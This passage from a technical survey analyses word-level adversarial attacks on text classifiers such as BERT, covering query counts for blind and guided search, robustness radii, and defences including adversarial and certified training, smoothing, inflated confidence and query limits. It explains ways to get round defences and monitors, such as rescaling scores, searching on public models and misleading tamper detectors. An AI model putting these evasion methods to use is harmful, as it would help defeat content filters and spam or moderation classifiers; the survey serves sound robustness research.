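The next table gives the results of both formulas for the eight-word review, assuming that there is one error within R + 1 changes and that the blind attacker searches only up to that distance.

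| Radius | Blind search, average queries | Guided search, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 1 | 371 | 19 |
| 2 | 3,871 | 24 |
| 3 | 25,746 | 29 |
| 4 | 113,246 | 34 |
| 5 | 331,996 | 39 |

In a 215-word review with five substitutes per word, raising the radius from 2 to 3 increases the number of queries from about 102 million to 27 billion for blind search, but only from 231 to 236 for guided search. Guided search needs five more queries each time the radius grows by one.

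An attacker can avoid even the linear growth against this classifier. Trying each of the 40 substitutes once in the original text reveals the effect of every swap. The attacker can then calculate the best combination and confirm it with one more query. Including the query for the original text, the attack takes 42 queries whatever the radius is.

### Diminishing returns

In a neural network, the effect of a swap depends on the other words, so following the scores might lead nowhere. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give a condition under which it works. For a set S of words, they define f(S) as the highest score that the wrong class can reach when the attacker may change only the words in S. The function is submodular if opening up one more word never helps more when other words are already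 open than when they are not:

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y), whenever Y contains all of X.

If f is submodular, a greedy search that keeps adding the most useful word reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score possible with the same number of changes. With two classes and f measured as a probability, this guarantees a flip only if the best combination of changes gives the wrong class a probability of at least 79%. Calculating f(S) requires trying every combination of substitutes for the words in S. Most greedy attacks avoid this by leaving earlier substitutes fixed, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

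Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network whose windows do not overlap and whose final weights are never negative. The proof also assumes that substitutes can only raise the filters' responses. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so once one window responds strongly, a change in another adds less. The second is a recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that flattens out as its input grows. The LSTM in their experiments carried 512 numbers, so the proof does not cover it.

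Their experiments also indicate how far the effects of individual word changes add up in practice. They attacked a convolutional network with three searches that used the same substitutes and could change up to 20% of the words. One chose substitutes from the gradient alone, which amounts to treating the network as a word-weight classifier. Another tried one word at a time and kept the change with the best score. The third, their own, used the gradient to select up to five words and then tried combinations of substitutes for them. The table shows success rates in per cent.

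| Texts | Gradient alone | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Email | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

Adding up predicted effects works badly, partly because a synonym can be too far from the original word for the gradient to predict its effect well. Testing real texts works much better, and the last search's lead suggests that some errors require a combination of words. But the last two searches also choose words differently, so combinations may not explain the whole lead.

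### A guarantee for local search

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, drop the requirement that f be submodular. Their local search starts from the original text and tries every one-word change, which can replace an original word, restore a replaced one or swap one substitute for another. The search moves to the best resulting text and repeats until no change improves the score. For the eight-word review, it tries 40 texts each round.

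If each step must raise the wrong class's probability by at least ε, there can be at most 1/ε steps. The number of queries is then at most proportional to V/ε, where V is the number of substitutes in all the lists. With 40 substitutes and a minimum improvement of 0.02, the search ends within about 2,000 queries, though it may not find an error. Neither the radius nor the number of neighbours appears in this limit.

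The guarantee on the final text's score depends on a submodularity index, which measures how far f departs from diminishing returns. If f is submodular and at least one word has more than two substitutes, the final text reaches at least half the highest possible score. Even if the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 98% on some neighbour, this guarantees only 49% for the final text, just short of a flip. If f is not submodular, the guarantee weakens and may become worthless.

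In practice f is almost never submodular. Liu and colleagues sampled 300 texts, 100 each from news, film-review sentences and IMDB reviews, and the condition held for only one. In a film review classified by BERT, substituting "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 2.92 millionths, but by 4.77 millionths when "cinema" had already been substituted.

Guided search can still work well when submodularity fails, since the condition is sufficient for good guidance but not necessary. The word-weight classifier also fails the condition if a standard logistic curve converts its margin into a probability. At a margin of 2.3, the wrong class has a probability of 9.1%, and replacing "honest" raises it by 7.7 percentage points. If the attacker has already replaced "beautifully", replacing "honest" raises it by 11.4 points. Returns increase, but greedy search still finds the best combination every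 time because the ranking of the swaps by usefulness never changes.

On short film reviews, local search succeeded against BERT on 92.9% of texts, compared with 78.6% for Jin and colleagues' word ranking with the same substitutes, but it used nearly five times as many queries. Word ranking therefore missed an error within the permitted changes for at least 14% of the reviews. For one film-review sentence, Liu and colleagues enumerated the whole perturbation space to calculate the guarantee. The guarantee came close to a probability of 0.5, and the search came close to the best possible score. An attacker could not use this calculation to save queries, since it requires the enumeration that the search is meant to avoid.

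### When the scores mislead

A classifier that defeats guidance is easy to construct. The film review's one error requires three particular swaps. Suppose the margin is exactly 2 for the original and for every other neighbour, and masking a word does not change the margin either. The ranking is then arbitrary, and the attacker has to search blindly, which takes 3,870 queries on average within three changes. The radius and the number of errors within three changes are the same as in the example that took 24 queries.

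Scores can also lead a search away from the error. Suppose each of the three swaps raises the margin by 0.3 until all three are in place, when the margin drops to −1, while replacing any of the other five words lowers it by 0.1. Word ranking, full greedy search and local search all replace those five words and leave the three that matter unchanged. They end with a margin of 1.5, and local search stops there because any single step towards the error raises the margin. Blind search would eventually find the error, which these three methods never do.

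Greedy attacks often succeed, which suggests that the scores of real classifiers seldom mislead an attacker this thoroughly. One likely reason is that most texts have many errors, and the attacker needs to reach only one. A low adversarial share may therefore also increase the number of queries a guided search needs, because the scores lead to fewer errors. When the classifier returns only labels, however, every robustness region looks as flat to the attacker as the one in the first example.

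### Counting the possible boundaries

These examples differ in how much the attacker has to find out. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) formalize this as a lower bound on the number of queries any search needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. The attacker can ask the classifier for a limited number of labels, and must then commit to a change for every possible input, each no larger than a given size.

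The query complexity is the smallest number of labels with which some attacker can cause at least half the errors possible with full knowledge of the classifier, for at least 99% of training sets. It applies to attacking the classifier as a whole, whereas text experiments count the queries needed to attack one text at a time. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an earlier definition that is closer to those experiments. In that definition, the attacker receives a list of inputs and has to find an adversarial example for every input that has one.

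Głuch and Urbanke's bound comes from counting:

1. Each label is one of two answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. The attacker therefore has at most 2^q different plans to choose from.
2. Different training sets produce different classifiers. Let s be the largest probability, over training sets, with which any single plan succeeds.
3. All the plans together then succeed with probability at most 2^q × s.
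4. If the attacker may fail with probability at most κ, then 2^q × s must be at least 1 − κ, which gives q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If the best single plan works against one possible classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound reaches 100 queries only if the best plan works against no more than about one in 10^30. Głuch and Urbanke say such a learning algorithm has high-entropy decision boundaries, meaning that the boundary varies so much with the training examples that an attacker who knows the algorithm learns little about where the errors are.

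Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to two artificial tasks. In the first, the two classes lie on parallel line segments in a plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary zigzags between the segments depending on where those examples lie. A query in one place gives almost no information about the boundary further along. They prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

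For a classifier that separates the same segments with a straight line, they expect a small fixed number of queries to be enough, because two binary searches locate two points on the line. If the line runs exactly midway, small changes cause no errors, and the query complexity is zero by definition. Query complexity compares the attacker with the best possible attack, so a low value can mean either that the classifier is easy to attack or that there are no adversarial examples to find.

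The second task is to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in d dimensions. In earlier experiments with 500 dimensions, a network with quadratic activations had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, but about half of all points were within 0.18 of a misclassified point. For a simplified model of this network, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since that many numbers describe the whole boundary.

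A further theorem relates the lower bound to the error rate. Suppose the learning algorithm mislabels each point, including points that an attacker could reach, with probability at most Cδ over training sets. If changes of the permitted size can cause errors on at least a fraction η of inputs, the query complexity is at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)). With η = 0.5, C = 1 and an error rate δ of 10^−20, the bound is about 64 queries. Halving the error rate raises the bound by one query but roughly doubles the number of queries that blind search needs. An attack may need many more queries than the bound, but a low error rate alone does not prove that it does.

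These results don't give a number for BERT, because their inputs are vectors that can move in any direction and s would be hard to calculate for a large network trained on text. The counting argument also depends on yes-or-no answers. A score can take many values, so an attacker who receives scores can distinguish far more than 2^q cases with q queries.

### A margin adjusted for sensitivity

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) connects distance to search when the attacker paraphrases real text. A proxy model measures how far a paraphrase moves from the original in meaning, and the attacker's budget η is the largest move allowed on this scale. The target model is the classifier under attack, and its margin γ is the distance from its internal representation of the text to the decision boundary.

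The margin alone does not determine how easy the label is to flip, because some texts have paraphrases that hardly move the proxy but move the target a long way. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore divide by the target's sensitivity:

Z = γ/√Σ, with Σ = gᵀB⁻¹g.

The vector g gives how far a small step in each paraphrasing direction moves the text relative to the boundary, and the matrix B gives how far such steps move the proxy. √Σ is the greatest movement towards the boundary per unit of budget. If the effects of small steps add up, the attacker can flip the label exactly when η exceeds Z, so Z is a robustness radius in the proxy's units of meaning.

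Suppose there are two independent directions. A unit step in the first moves the text 3 units towards the boundary and the proxy by 1, while a unit step in the second moves the text 1 unit towards the boundary and the proxy by 0.2. Then Σ = 3²/1² + 1²/0.2² = 34, of which 25 comes from the second direction. With a margin of 2, Z is about 0.34, compared with about 0.67 if only the first direction existed.

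In the same model, covering a region can take far more candidates than finding an error in it. To be sure of coming close to the worst paraphrase by random sampling, the attacker has to fill the region with candidates at some spacing δ. The number required grows roughly as (1/δ)^q, where q is the number of directions. With 32 directions and a spacing of a tenth of the budget, the attacker needs about 10^32 candidates. But the model gives a formula for the single direction that reaches the boundary fastest, and ten candidates along it are enough at the same spacing.

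An attacker with the network's parameters can calculate this direction. An attacker who sees only scores could in principle estimate it with about one query per direction, since the proxy is the attacker's own model. But real paraphrases seldom lie exactly along the chosen direction, and the formula holds only for small changes.

### Tests on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the model on FinBERT, which classifies financial statements as positive, negative or neutral. They drew 200 sentences whose sentiment all human annotators had agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. In one set of calculations, each word could become a mixture of words, which allows small steps. Another set covered 185 sentences and used real paraphrases from an attack program, with a median of 35 per sentence.

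With the real paraphrases, Z was a good predictor of which sentences were vulnerable, meaning that some paraphrase flipped their label within the median budget. When a vulnerable sentence was compared with one that was not, Z was lower for the vulnerable one 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5). The rank correlation between Z and the distance to the nearest label-flipping paraphrase was 0.58, over 184 sentences.

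These figures probably overstate how well Z predicts attack outcomes. Calculating Z requires FinBERT's internal representations of the same paraphrases whose labels it predicts, so the attacker would already have run FinBERT on every one of them. The comparison also leaves out the plain margin, so the figures don't show how much the adjustment for sensitivity adds.

The next table shows the share of sentences for which a search found a flip at the largest budgets, by the number of paraphrases it could try.

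| Search | Share of sentences flipped |
|---|---|
| 4 random paraphrases | 0.11 |
| 25 random paraphrases | 0.31 |
| All paraphrases for the sentence | 0.39 |
| Prediction of the linear model | 0.97 |

The search accounts for some of the difference between 0.39 and 0.97. The paraphrases barely covered the direction that matters, leaving a typical gap along it of about 83% of the budget. Failing to find an adversarial example among a few dozen paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a sentence is robust.

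But the linear model also predicts too many flips. It allows any blend of paraphrases, including blends that don't correspond to a real sentence. In the calculations with mixed words, the real movement towards the boundary also levelled off at larger budgets, while the predicted movement kept growing. For every sentence, the nearest real flip was further away than Z predicted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend using Z to rank texts by vulnerability, not to predict the exact distance to a flip.

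Oddly, 184 sentences had a paraphrase that flipped the label, but the search through all paraphrases succeeded on only 39%. This may be because the search counted only movement towards the closest rival class and within the budgets tested.

The worst-case certificate was much too cautious because it allows for the most damaging direction for any possible decision boundary, not just FinBERT's. The resulting sensitivity was typically about 110 times Σ with mixed words and 30 times Σ with real paraphrases. Since Z depends on the square root of the sensitivity, the certified distance was roughly a tenth to a fifth of Z. None of the tests counted the queries of a guided attack, so they do not show whether sentences with a high Z take more queries to attack when an error exists.

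### Texts that are easy to attack

If distance to the nearest error were a stable property of a text, an attacker could pick easy targets without querying the classifier. Raina and Gales (2023) studied this for images in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They extended it to text in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which defines a text's attackability as the smallest change in meaning, measured by embeddings, at which a given attack succeeds.

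They measured it on BERT and two similar models with the attack of Jin and colleagues, and trained small networks to predict which texts were easiest to attack. They then tested the predictors on finding the easy targets for ELECTRA, a model the predictors had never seen. The predictors scored 0.46 on film-review sentences and 0.52 on tweets, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Choosing the texts on which ELECTRA was least confident scored 0.24 and 0.46. Low confidence is a poor guide to where errors are close, which fits Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's argument that the margin needs adjusting.

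The predictors no longer did better than confidence at finding easy targets when the attack was BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest successful change under each attack, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.03 to 0.17. They attribute this to the attacks' different rules for substitutes, which give the same text different neighbours. The attacks also measure distance differently, and each finds only an upper bound on the smallest change, so part of the disagreement may come from the measurements.

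A text that survives one attack is often vulnerable to another. Four attacks on BERT each succeeded on 64% to 81% of film-review sentences, and at least one succeeded on 96.1%. The other 3.9% survived all four, whereas only about 0.3% would have if the attacks failed independently of each other. Some texts therefore seem to be harder to attack under several sets of rules. Consistent with this, the predictors kept some of their advantage at identifying the most robust film-review sentences under BAE.

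An attacker who can choose the text benefits from these differences. Suppose half of a spammer's messages take 24 queries to get past a filter and the other half take 3,870. The average is 1,947 queries, but a spammer who can tell the two kinds apart needs only 24 per message. *SALMAN* (2025) ranks the inputs of transformer language models by local robustness and reports that such rankings can strengthen attacks. Enlarging the robustness regions of most texts does little to stop this spammer as long as some messages still take few queries.

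## Defences that enlarge the region and defences that only slow the search

A defence can protect a text by moving errors further from it or making them rarer. Both change the labels the classifier gives to reworded texts. A defence can also leave every error in place and only make them harder to find.

An operator can hide a classifier's errors simply by changing how it reports its scores. The word-weight classifier has a margin of 2.3 on the eight-word review, which a logistic curve converts into 90.9% confidence. Replacing "honest" lowers this to 83.2%, so the attacker learns that the word matters. If the operator multiplies every margin by 100 before converting it, a service that shows two decimal places reports 100.00% for the original and for every version with one word replaced. The labels don't change, so the radius is still 4 and a random search still takes about 3,900 queries. But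 word ranking, which took at most 48 queries, no longer works because the reported scores are all the same.

### How to tell them apart

Any of these defences can lower an attack's success rate and raise its number of queries, so other measurements have to separate them.

| Effect of the defence | Radius | Errors among random neighbours | Differently guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves errors away | Larger | Usually fewer | Fails within the new radius |
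| Makes errors rarer | May be unchanged | Fewer | May still succeed |
| Hides errors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Succeeds about as often as before |

Sampling random neighbours needs only labels, so uninformative scores cannot distort it. If the classifier's answers vary at random, the tester should also resubmit unaltered texts, as Lan and colleagues did, to see how many labels change without an attack.

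A certificate can prove that a defence has enlarged the region if the share of texts certified with the defence exceeds the share that survived an attack without it. In the IMDB experiments of Jia and colleagues, certified training easily met this condition, but training on randomly reworded copies of the texts did not, so the second method may not have enlarged the region.

If a defence has no certificate, a tester can raise the query budget or change the attack. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, two attacks that used fewer queries left one classifier with accuracies of 44.3% and 27.6%. A genetic search with more queries reduced its accuracy to 5.8%, but changed nearly twice as many words. The detector of malicious web requests in *WADBERT* (2026) held up reasonably well against attacks without access to its parameters, but much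 less well against one that used its gradients to choose words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that a filter called DataFilter substantially reduced the success of a fixed attack, but lost most of this protection once the attack was adapted to the filter.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the classifier the correct labels of texts that an attack has altered:

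1. Attack some of the training texts, using the classifier in its current state.
2. Add the altered texts, with their original labels, to a pool.
3. Train the classifier on a mixture of texts from the pool and unaltered texts.
4. Return to step 1, because the attack may now find different errors.

A simpler version, adversarial data augmentation, generates the altered texts once, from an ordinarily trained classifier. Either way, the attack needs many runs of the classifier for each text. A faster method alters the word vectors instead:

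1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how to move the vectors so that the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, rises fastest.
2. Move the vectors a fixed distance in that direction. If they have moved further than a limit ε in total, pull them back to that limit.
3. Repeat this several times, then train the network to give the moved vectors the original label.

The moved vectors rarely correspond to real words, but training on them can still help, as *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* found for its own detector.

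Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attack limits. Each attack could use up to 50 substitutes per word and 50 queries for each word of the text, and could change up to 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in an IMDB review. The table shows results for Jin and colleagues' attack on 1,000 texts from each collection. FreeLB trains on moved vectors, and FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version without the limit ε. RanMASK and SAFER are smoothing methods, which in this comparison average the scores of altered copies instead of counting votes.

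| Defence | News: success (%) | Queries | IMDB: success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 317 | 88.8 | 488 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 58.9 | 405 | 79.5 | 837 |
| FreeLB | 66.7 | 382 | 68.3 | 605 |
| FreeLB++ | 46.0 | 419 | 51.0 | 1,026 |
| SAFER | 66.1 | 350 | 57.8 | 1,702 |
| RanMASK | 58.7 | 583 | 74.6 | 1,493 |

FreeLB++ reduced attack success the most on both collections, and accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1% on news and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB. The usual limit on movement, ε, had apparently been too tight. In a separate test on news, raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under attack from 30.5% to 45.8%.

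The defences rank differently by attack success rate than by number of queries. On IMDB, RanMASK tripled the number of queries, but three-quarters of the attacks still succeeded. If the averages include failed attacks, finding an adversarial example for an IMDB review took about 550 queries without a defence and about 2,000 with either RanMASK or FreeLB++. Part of this increase comes from the failed attacks, which had usually tried every word they could, so the figures don't show that each remaining error was harder to find.

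They also don't show how far the region grew, because Li and colleagues measured only attack success. Against BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, FreeLB++ reduced attack success on news from 71.0% to 56.2%. That reduction is less than half what it achieved against Jin and colleagues' attack, and slightly smaller than the original FreeLB's. Results also depend on the perturbation space a defence uses. Giving SAFER the attacker's lists of substitutes lowered the success of Jin and colleagues' attack on news from 66.1% to 50.3%. A defender who doesn't know those lists may enlarge the region for the wrong set of neighbours.

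### LEAF: training against character edits

LEAF applies adversarial training to a text encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector for other programs to use. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, developed it for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each training text, LEAF:

1. Picks 50 random positions and puts a space at each in turn, then keeps the position where this moves the encoder's output furthest from the original vector.
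2. Tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the output furthest.
3. Trains the encoder to give the altered text nearly the same vector as the unmodified encoder gave the original.

LEAF rejects edits that create a new English word, because they may change the meaning. The third step needs no class labels, and programs that already use CLIP can switch to the new encoder without retraining.

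The team tested the encoders on news topics with Charmer, a strong character-editing attack. Charmer succeeded most often on all four kinds of text where Lan and colleagues tried eight text-editing methods. With one edit allowed, LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. It also did better than the original encoder with two to five edits, although it was trained with only one.

Choosing the edits carefully accounted for about half of the gain. Training on one random edit per text raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for the full LEAF method. Training on Charmer's edits was hardly better than LEAF and much slower. On a smaller encoder, Charmer took 15 to 118 seconds to attack a batch of 128 texts, while LEAF took about three.

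If 63.3% of texts survive a one-edit attack, at most 63.3% have a correct label and a radius of at least one character. The true share may be lower because Charmer does not try every edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give no certificate for these encoders, so the gain is good evidence of a larger region but does not prove it.

### Certified training

Adversarial training corrects the worst neighbour that an attack has found, while certified training works on a limit that covers all of them:

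1. Use interval bounds to calculate the lowest margin that any permitted rewording of a training text could have.
2. Calculate the loss as if the text really had this margin.
3. Add the ordinary loss on the unaltered text, and adjust the network to reduce the total.
4. Repeat, usually starting with small boxes around the word vectors and enlarging them to full size as training proceeds.

In the small network from the section on certificates, the lowest true margin was 1, but the interval method could guarantee only −2. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), adversarial training gives a loss of 0.31 for "plodding" and changes the network only a little. Certified training computes the loss from the guaranteed bound, which gives 2.13, and keeps changing the network until the proof succeeds.

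Certified training therefore changes even networks that are already correct on every neighbour. This may be one reason why accuracy on unaltered texts fell in Jia and colleagues' experiments. Certified training also needs the list of permitted substitutes in advance. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a defender cannot decide which synonyms an attacker will use.

### Robustness from uninformative scores

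SAFER and RanMASK can combine the results from their altered copies by averaging the scores or by counting how many copies vote for each class. Suppose a swap lowers the score for "favourable" from 97% to 80% on each of 100 copies. The average reveals the change, but the vote stays at 100 to 0.

Li and colleagues attacked the averaging and voting versions of each defence on news. Switching from averages to votes lowered the attack's success rate from 66.1% to 17.6% against SAFER, and from 77.3% to 26.9% against a version of RanMASK that masks only 5% of the words. The attack succeeded 79.6% of the time against BERT without a defence, so nearly all of this RanMASK version's apparent robustness came from counting votes. Averages and votes can disagree on some texts, so voting may have removed a few errors, but Li and colleagues mainly attribute the drop to the missing scores. They did not try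 a label-only attack, which would have tested this directly.

Extreme confidence has the same effect as voting. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) inflated the confidence of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, without changing any labels. An attacker with the raw scores can undo this by dividing them by a constant, the "temperature", chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary labelled texts. The attacker then searches with the rescaled scores and submits the result to the unmodified classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy on short film reviews. The attack is again that of Jin and colleagues.

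| Classifier | Without attack | Attack on original scores | Attack on rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | not needed |
| Same classifier, confidence inflated | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial training on moved vectors | 88.2 | 19.9 | not needed |
| Same training with normalised gradients | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 |

Inflated confidence tripled the accuracy under attack, and rescaling removed the whole gain. The inflation in the last row was unintentional. Normalising the gradients, a step in one method of adversarial training, made the network almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. A developer who ran only the standard attack would have wrongly concluded that the method had made the network much more robust.

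Raina and colleagues also obtained a smaller but more durable gain by training at a high temperature. This brings the predicted probabilities closer together, so the network has to push its raw scores further apart. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under attack was 26.8% after rescaling, compared with 18.8% at the normal temperature. Accuracy without an attack fell by one point. The gain persisted under three other attacks, but the team did not certify the region.

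Rescaling requires sufficiently precise scores. If a service rounds them all to 100.00%, the attacker has to use a label-only search. In the experiments described in the section on label-only searches, this usually succeeded when the search could change many words.

### Larger models

A larger model might have a larger region, or it might only require more computation per query. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Their attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text and left its words unchanged, so the results concern attack success in a different perturbation space from the one used to define the robustness region for rewordings.

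Larger models were harder to attack on only some tasks. On IMDB, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power the attacker used. Attacks on larger Pythia models took more steps to reach the same success rate, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Larger models in both families still took more computing power to attack, since every step involves running the model.

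Adversarial training made a bigger difference than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to the pool and trained on 1,000 texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power.

For any one model size, the attacker still had the advantage, because when the defender doubled the computing power for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double its own. The results shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computing power than attack. After adversarial training, larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack inserted its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model reliably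 resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, measures how often attacks that actually reword the text succeed and how many queries they use. It compares BERT with the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The table shows the share of all texts whose label changed and the average number of queries, including those from failed attacks.

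| Texts | Attack | BERT: changed (%) | Queries | Gemma 7B: changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | Jin and colleagues | 92 | 661 | 51 | 1,133 |
| Partisan news | BERT-Attack | 96 | 648 | 75 | 1,561 |
| Propaganda | Jin and colleagues | 77 | 58 | 62 | 70 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 70 | 80 | 67 | 87 |
| Fact checking | Jin and colleagues | 70 | 106 | 63 | 114 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 77 | 147 | 85 | 142 |
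| Rumours | Jin and colleagues | 41 | 657 | 36 | 679 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 44 | 774 | 52 | 977 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than their predecessors, based on the best attack for each task and a score that also rewards similarity to the original text. In fact checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT when the researchers attacked only a selected group of texts. But Jin and colleagues' attack worked less well on Gemma in all four tasks, and partisan news articles were much harder to attack on Gemma with either method.

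Robustness also depends on the kind of edit. An attack that alters single characters changed 53% of BERT's fact-checking labels but only 6% of Gemma 7B's. *FLUKE* (2025) found a similar pattern with fixed edits to maths problems. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters reduced its failure rate from 10% to 2% for spelling changes, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

Both BODEGA and the experiments of Howe and colleagues contradict the idea that size alone makes a classifier robust, but they measure the attacker's effort differently. Howe and colleagues count computing power, which rises with model size even if the number of queries does not. The query count is a better measure for an attacker who uses someone else's online classifier, because that attacker doesn't run the model. The models in BODEGA also differ in training as well as size, because the team trained all of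 BERT but only a small set of parameters added to Gemma.

### Embedding dimension, training data and public models

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained LSTMs on IMDB with word vectors of 100 to 1,100 dimensions. Adversarial examples made for one LSTM reduced its accuracy to between 22% and 33%, but the other LSTMs still labelled 68% to 86% of the same texts correctly. They therefore propose a vote among LSTMs with different dimensions, which reached 64% to 86% accuracy.

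This experiment measures how well adversarial examples transfer, not the size of the region. Every LSTM was vulnerable to the attack aimed at it, and vulnerability showed no clear trend from 100 to 1,100 dimensions. The team didn't aim an attack at the vote, so the combined classifier could have as many errors as its members. By contrast, La Malfa and colleagues measured a lower bound on the region's size, the proven embedding radius, and found that it shrank with more dimensions.

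In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) used a simple model to predict the average success rate of four attacks on BERT from 13 features of the training data, such as average length and number of classes. The training data were samples from nine text collections, and the model's typical error was about four percentage points. Classifiers were more vulnerable when their training texts formed clearly separated clusters. This correlation with attack success doesn't show that mixing the clusters would enlarge the region.

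Widely used public models are often vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six attacks on 20 classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average. Training a model further for a new purpose usually increased attack success for BERT models but reduced it for ELECTRA models. Again, the team measured only attack success.

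### Query limits and monitoring

A query limit doesn't change any labels, so its value depends only on how many errors an attacker can find within it. For the word-weight classifier with informative scores, a limit of 100 queries doesn't stop the attacker, because word ranking needs at most 48. With hidden scores, an attacker who draws random neighbours has a 2.5% chance of finding an error within 100 queries, or about 6% by replacing all eight words each time. A limit and uninformative scores therefore protect this review much better together than either does alone.

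Real classifiers usually make more errors on heavily changed texts, which weakens the combination. When Guo and colleagues cut the query limit for Yelp reviews by two thirds, the success rate of Jin and colleagues' attack fell by more than half. The label-only attacks, which search more efficiently, succeeded almost as often as before, though they had to change more words.

Przybyła and colleagues list query limits among the restrictions that make attacks much harder. They add that online platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, so an attacker may not get scores at all. However, a limit applies only to queries that reach the protected service. Qin and colleagues found that 71.3% of the adversarial examples that fooled a public model also fooled a classifier derived from it. An operator who builds on a public model therefore can't rely on a query limit to prevent attacks,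 because an attacker can do much of the search on the public model.

Operators can monitor queries to try to detect a search in progress. Many attacks submit long series of nearly identical texts, which Raina and colleagues say an operator is more likely to notice and block. The queries for choosing a temperature are much less conspicuous because they are ordinary, unaltered texts. People also revise and resubmit their own messages, so a monitor strict enough to catch attacks that need only a few dozen queries would also block some legitimate users.

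*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a way to mislead detectors that look for signs of tampering in a single text. The altered texts lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 36 to 61 percentage points on average, although the classifier still labelled the texts correctly. A check based on the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy, but the confidence scores it relies on may be uninformative.

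## Which neighbours ought to keep their label

Every radius, adversarial share and query count depends on a list of permitted rewordings and on the assumption that all of them deserve the original label. Where that assumption is false, the measurements count correct answers as errors. Suppose four of the 40 one-word changes to the eight-word review really make it unfavourable. A perfect classifier changes its label on exactly those four. Under the definitions used so far, its radius is 0, its adversarial share at one change is a tenth, and blind search among the 40 finds an "adversarial example" after about eight queries. The same definitions give the largest possible radius to a classifier that calls every text favourable.

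### Hard cases

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines texts produced by the attack of Jin and colleagues. One film review praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. "Sappy" is close in meaning to "romantic" but is a complaint, so the new label is arguably right. "Motorbike" is related to "ride" only in a sense that the review didn't intend.

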